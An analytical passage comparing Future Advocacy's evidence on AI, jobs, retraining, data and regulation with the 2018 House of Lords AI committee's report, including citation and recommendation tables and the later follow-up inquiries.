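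The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence cited more than 20 witnesses in its report's discussion of regulation, but not Future Advocacy. Perhaps Future Advocacy's submission took no firm position, or perhaps the committee had better examples. The committee divided witnesses into three groups. Some, including techUK and the Law Society, thought existing law was enough, others wanted immediate action, and a third group preferred to move cautiously and in stages. The campaign group Big Brother Watch supported a separate AI regulator, while the Open Rights Group feared that a new body would overlap with existing ones.

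Future Advocacy's other publications, none of which was evidence to the committee, show wider interests than the hearing suggests. According to Stop Killer Robots, it wrote in 2016 that AI's ability to replace humans in military decisions raised "profound questions". Its survey that year measured public support for a ban on autonomous weapons, but this does not establish that Future Advocacy itself wanted one.

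Future Advocacy dealt with regulation more directly in *Ethical, Social, and Political challenges of artificial intelligence in health*, a 2018 study for the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity. The study drew on interviews with clinicians, technologists and ethicists, and on discussions with patients, to produce a list of questions for policymakers. These included whether existing rules were adequate for AI and what duty of care a developer owes when an algorithm is meant for medicine or research.

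In the study, Future Advocacy also asked how to regulate algorithms that keep learning after doctors start using them. A regulator can test a fixed program once and approve it, but a program that keeps adjusting to new patients may behave differently a year later, so the original test no longer shows that it is safe. The regulator would then have to test it repeatedly, limit how far it could change, or require the developer to freeze it. Future Advocacy then asked how health regulators should work with an AI regulator, if the country ever created one. It had evidently thought about such a body by 2018, but it did not recommend creating one in that list.

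## Where did the committee agree with Future Advocacy, and where did it differ?

The committee agreed with Future Advocacy that AI could widen inequality between regions, that workers would need retraining, and that schools should teach creative skills as well as computing. It was not convinced by basic income and made no recommendation on taxing automation. Other witnesses had made most of the shared points too, so the agreement does not show that Future Advocacy persuaded the committee.

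### What the committee cited

Between paragraphs 176 and 272 of its report, the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence cites Future Advocacy or Buston 12 times. Seven of the citations are to the written submission, three to the hearing and two to the constituency study. (Future Intelligence, which the committee also quotes, was a different organisation.)

| Paragraph | Source | Point it supports |
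|---|---|---|
| 176 | Written submission | Britain's technology companies could lose EU workers after Brexit |
| 224 | Constituency study | Automation may have little net effect on jobs nationally but very different effects across regions |
| 227 | Hearing | Many forecasts of job losses have little evidence behind them |
| 228 | Written submission | Employers will not necessarily automate every job that machines could do |
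| 229 | Constituency study | The public worries less about its own jobs than many experts do |
| 233 | Written submission | Retraining can prevent redundancies |
| 234 | Written submission | Semi-automated lorries could threaten jobs in haulage |
| 243 | Written submission | Schools should teach coding and science, but also creativity and interpersonal skills |
| 269 | Hearing | The Midlands and the north may suffer more than London |
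| 271 | Written submission | Basic income trials deserve support |
| 271 | Hearing | A cash payment would not replace the sense of purpose people get from work |
| 272 | Written submission | A robot tax might replace lost revenue |

Judging by these citations, Future Advocacy presented a robot tax in its submission as a possible way to replace lost income tax and National Insurance, but wanted more work on whether it would hold back innovation. By November, Buston had dismissed a literal robot tax, which suggests that the organisation's view had changed. The committee reported only the earlier position, so paragraph 272 makes Future Advocacy look keener on the idea than Buston was.

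The committee also attributed Moore's phrase "evidence light" to Buston, who had accepted that forecasts were uncertain but defended his study.

Paragraph 228 reflects better on Future Advocacy. It shows that the submission distinguished technical potential from real risk. Some newspapers, and later Future Advocacy itself, blurred the two.

The committee's chart of public worry about jobs, on page 74, uses Future Advocacy's YouGov poll. YouGov asked people how worried they were that AI would replace their job "in the near future", and those who were not working could answer "not applicable". The phrase "in the near future" gave people another reason not to worry about estimates for the early 2030s.

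The committee compared the poll with one by the think tank Demos, which questioned 1,234 adults in October 2017. In the Demos poll, 35 percent saw a risk to their current job from future AI and automation, while 7 percent told YouGov they were worried. Much of the difference is probably due to wording, because Demos asked about risk rather than worry, and about future developments in general.

### How the recommendations compare

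The table below compares Future Advocacy's main requests with the committee's conclusions. "Agreed" means only that the two positions matched.

| Subject | Future Advocacy's position | The committee's conclusion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Help workers learn new skills | Expand the National Retraining Scheme, with matching funds from industry (236) | Agreed |
| Research on jobs | Study in detail who will lose from automation | Keep analysing AI's development and prepare policy responses (231) | Agreed in part |
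| Foreign talent | Keep recruiting from abroad after Brexit | Offer more visas for AI skills (182) | Agreed |
| Schools | Publish a White Paper and transform the system | Train teachers faster and protect the arts and humanities (250, 257–258) | Same aim, different remedy |
| Regions | Draw up regional strategies, with support for people who lose their jobs | Address AI-related inequality through the industrial strategy (276) | Same problem, different remedy |
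| Personal data | Let people consent to a specific use for a specific period | Represent people in data trusts and extend the Open Banking model (82, 87) | Same problem, different remedy |
| Leadership | Appoint a minister for AI, as Susskind proposed | Give tasks to new advisory bodies (59, 106) | Same problem, different remedy |
| Basic income | Run a pilot | Watch Scotland's experiments (275) | Same problem, no UK pilot |
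| Tax | Consider new models | No recommendation | Passed over |

### Jobs and retraining

Future Advocacy's example of successful retraining was Accenture, a consultancy that said it had automated 17,000 jobs without anyone losing their job. This was the company's own account of what happened to its staff. A large company can move people into other roles if it has vacancies, but a warehouse worker in a town with few other employers may not find another job.

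The committee's report included a warning from Susskind, who doubted that redundant lorry drivers would often have the education to retrain as software engineers. The committee still supported the government's National Retraining Scheme, which would begin with £64 million for digital and construction skills. If industry matched that sum, as the committee wanted, the total would be £128 million. If all of it went to the 2.2 million haulage and logistics employees whose jobs Future Advocacy thought semi-automated lorries might threaten, it would come to about £58 each.

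The committee cited sources other than Future Advocacy on retraining and on call centres, Buston's main example of sudden job losses. It said that many witnesses supported retraining and gave seven examples in a footnote, including Susskind, IBM and Amnesty International. On call centres, it quoted Contact Centre Systems, a company whose stated opinion was that the industry would need 40 percent fewer people by 2020 and 70 percent fewer by 2025.

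The committee heard very different forecasts, called them "inevitably speculative" and asked for continuous analysis of AI's development. Buston wanted more specific research into which groups and places would lose out. A national programme could track total employment well but miss local job losses, such as those at a town's call centre.

### Schools and foreign workers

Future Advocacy wrote that reforms to technical education should promote creativity, adaptability, caring and interpersonal skills as well as science and coding. The committee took a similar view, warning the government not to expand computing at the expense of arts and humanities, which it thought would probably become more important as AI spread.

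Others had made this case more forcefully. Andrew Orlowski, a technology journalist, said his children's primary school taught algorithms every week but history only once or twice a term. Miles Berry, an education lecturer who had helped design the computing curriculum, called breadth and balance "absolutely paramount". He also told the committee that ministers had left out much of his group's material on the social and ethical effects of technology. The committee asked the government to restore it, a request Buston had not made at the hearing.

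The committee did not take up Buston's call for a White Paper. It wanted the government to move faster on its existing promise of £84 million to train 8,000 computer science teachers. That would bring results sooner than rewriting the whole education system, but would do less to develop the creativity and resilience that Buston wanted from primary school onwards.

On immigration, the committee quoted Future Advocacy's warning that Britain had 180,000 EU workers in technology and had not yet confirmed the visa rules they would face after Brexit. It also noted that more of the digital workforce came from outside the EU (7 percent) than from other EU countries (6 percent). The committee proposed adding machine learning to the list of shortage occupations, which would make it easier to hire from outside Europe, after a suggestion from Eileen Burbidge, a technology investor.

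### Regions, basic income and tax

The committee judged the risk of greater regional inequality "very real". It repeated Buston's view that most of London might do well while parts of the Midlands and the north suffered. It did not mention that two of the five most exposed seats in his study were in west London. It also cited Sarah O'Connor of the *Financial Times*, who argued that inequality would be hard to reduce without new jobs in smaller towns, because people move less readily than economists might like.

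The committee criticised the government for not dealing explicitly with AI-related inequality in its industrial strategy or in its evidence to the inquiry. It wanted ministers to set out a plan, and it wanted the Social Mobility Commission, an advisory body, to cover automation in its annual report. But as the committee itself had noted, all four of the commission's members had recently resigned over a lack of progress. The committee's conclusions on inequality do not include the financial and psychological help that Buston wanted for people who lost their jobs.

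The committee cited Future Advocacy as one of seven witnesses who supported pilots of basic income. It also cited Buston as one of four sources for the concern that money cannot replace the purpose people find in work. Buston held both views, so both citations are accurate. The committee was "not yet convinced" about basic income and preferred to watch the Scottish councils' work on trials, expecting to wait years for results. It reported an official estimate that a scheme for the whole of Scotland would cost £12.3 billion.

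The committee did not explain why it made no recommendation on a robot tax or on the wider shift of income from workers to owners that worried Buston. Part of the reason may be that the committee was cross-party and wanted AI policy to rest on consensus, which would have been harder to reach on tax than on training teachers. When the Lords debated the report in November 2018, Clement-Jones (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report)*, praised the committee's members for their "high degree of unanimity".

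### Data and new institutions

The committee's chapter on data does not cite Future Advocacy, although it deals with several of Buston's concerns. Olivier Thereaux of the Open Data Institute illustrated the problem of friends' data with the example of a phone call, whose record concerns both callers and the companies that connect them. Partly for this reason, the committee decided to discuss who controls data rather than who owns it.

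Buston's plan relied on individual consent, whereas the committee put more emphasis on shared arrangements. The government planned to set up data trusts, under which organisations would share data on agreed terms. The committee wanted the people whose data the trusts held to have a say in how the trusts were run. It also wanted other industries to learn from Open Banking, which lets customers tell their bank to share their financial records with another company.

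Open Banking is close to Buston's idea because the company needs the customer's express permission. The committee also described projects that would give people a personal store for their data and let them decide who could use it. But it did not recommend that permission should normally expire, which was central to Buston's proposal.

The committee was also more worried than Future Advocacy about access to data. Small companies and universities had told it that they could not get enough good data to compete with large technology companies, so the committee wanted public bodies to release more, with safeguards. It also asked the competition authority to review whether large companies were monopolising data. Buston mentioned the shortage of good data but did not ask for either measure at the hearing.

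Two weeks after Buston supported Susskind's call for a minister for AI, the government announced several new bodies in its industrial strategy. The committee gave these bodies much of the work it wanted done. The AI Council, for example, would help industry tell consumers when AI was making important decisions about them, and the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation would produce guidance on making AI systems understandable. The new bodies could provide expertise, but would have no more power than Susskind's minister to make other departments cooperate, and probably less.

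### Regulation and the five principles

The committee decided AI-specific regulation was "not appropriate at this stage". It thought existing regulators were best placed to deal with AI in their own sectors, if they had enough money and power. The same image-recognition method might help a car to detect pedestrians and a hospital to detect tumours, for instance, but the consequences of a mistake and the tests needed to prevent one would differ greatly. In 2016 the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee had also thought it too soon for AI-specific rules, and in 2017 the Royal Society had favoured a sector-by-sector approach.

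*Artificial Intelligence in the UK*, a summary of the report by the law firm Bird & Bird, adds that the committee saw no need for an AI regulator. None of this was a rejection of Future Advocacy, since Buston had not asked for a regulator or a new law at the hearing, and none of the 12 citations concerns regulation.

The committee said nobody should deploy a system that could substantially affect a person's life unless the system could fully explain its decisions, even if this meant delaying the use of some neural networks. It also wanted regulators to have the power to require more transparent systems where safety was critical, even when those systems were less accurate. These rules are demanding, and some regulators might have needed new legislation to enforce them.

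For the time being, the committee proposed five principles as the basis of a shared ethical code. AI should serve the common good. It should be intelligible and fair. Nobody should use it to weaken people's data rights or privacy. Everyone should have the right to an education that helps them flourish alongside AI. Nobody should give AI the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive people.

The committee hoped these principles would quickly give people clarity and could support regulation later if the country needed it. The principle on education is the closest to Buston's final recommendation at the hearing. The last principle covers autonomous weapons, the subject of Future Advocacy's 2016 poll.

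### Superintelligence

The committee considered the prospect of superintelligent machines but thought the real risks of AI were "far more mundane, yet still pressing". Its main reason was that recent progress had been in narrow systems. It saw "little to no progress" towards machines with general intelligence, citing only the written evidence of Michael Wooldridge, an Oxford computer scientist.

The committee also had historical and technical reasons for caution. Researchers had made large promises before, and periods of disappointment had followed. Some witnesses thought deep learning, the technique behind most recent advances, might soon reach its limits. The committee even cited Bostrom, who had written a book about superintelligence, as saying that no AI system could yet reproduce human common sense.

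Other witnesses complained that talk of superintelligence distracted people from more immediate problems. Many who thought the public too negative about AI were researchers or had links to its development, and they feared a backlash like the one against genetically modified crops. Their interest in calming the public is a reason to examine their argument carefully, though it does not make them wrong. Slow progress up to 2018 was weak evidence about the following decades. A single language model can now write software, translate and answer medical questions, so the committee's picture of separate, narrow systems is out of date.

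Buston had not raised this subject, so the committee was not disagreeing with him here either. Its focus on nearer problems suited his evidence about jobs.

### What happened next

In a letter of 27 June 2018, the science and digital ministers, Gyimah and James (2018), told Lord Clement-Jones that the government welcomed the report and found it "well-informed". The UK Government published its *Government response to House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee’s Report* (2018) the next day. Computer Weekly's *Government welcomes Lords AI report, vaunts industrial strategy* (2018) calls the response supportive. However, the industrial strategy in that headline is the one the committee had criticised for neglecting AI-related inequality.

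The Lords returned to the subject in 2020. According to UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Committee*, a list of the follow-up inquiry's publications, the Senior Deputy Speaker wrote to the science minister in February and the minister replied in September. The Liaison Committee, which oversees the work of Lords committees, published "AI in the UK: No Room for Complacency" on 18 December.

The Liaison Committee's main criticism was that the government needed to coordinate its AI policy better, according to UK Parliament's *No room for government complacency on artificial intelligence, says new Lords report* (2020). It called for a Cabinet committee to direct that policy. Because this would bring senior ministers together, it was closer to Susskind's proposal for a minister than the advisory bodies of 2018 had been. The Liaison Committee also wanted the government to move from deciding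 on ethical principles to putting them into practice.

The Lords still recommended retraining, according to the trade body techUK. They had not changed their minds on regulation. The law firm CMS concluded from the follow-up report that a separate AI law was not an option in Britain for the time being, unlike in the EU.

In the UK Government's *Government Response to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), ministers said they took the warning about complacency seriously. The Lords did not debate the follow-up report until 25 May 2022, seventeen months after its publication. In that debate, *AI in the UK (Liaison Committee Report)*, Clement-Jones (2022) spoke of the pace of development since the first inquiry.

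Some members later wanted to go further on regulation. Lord Holmes, a member of the 2018 committee, introduced a private member's bill to create an AI authority in 2023 and reintroduced it in 2025. In July 2026, the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee was finishing its own inquiry into AI and the workforce.
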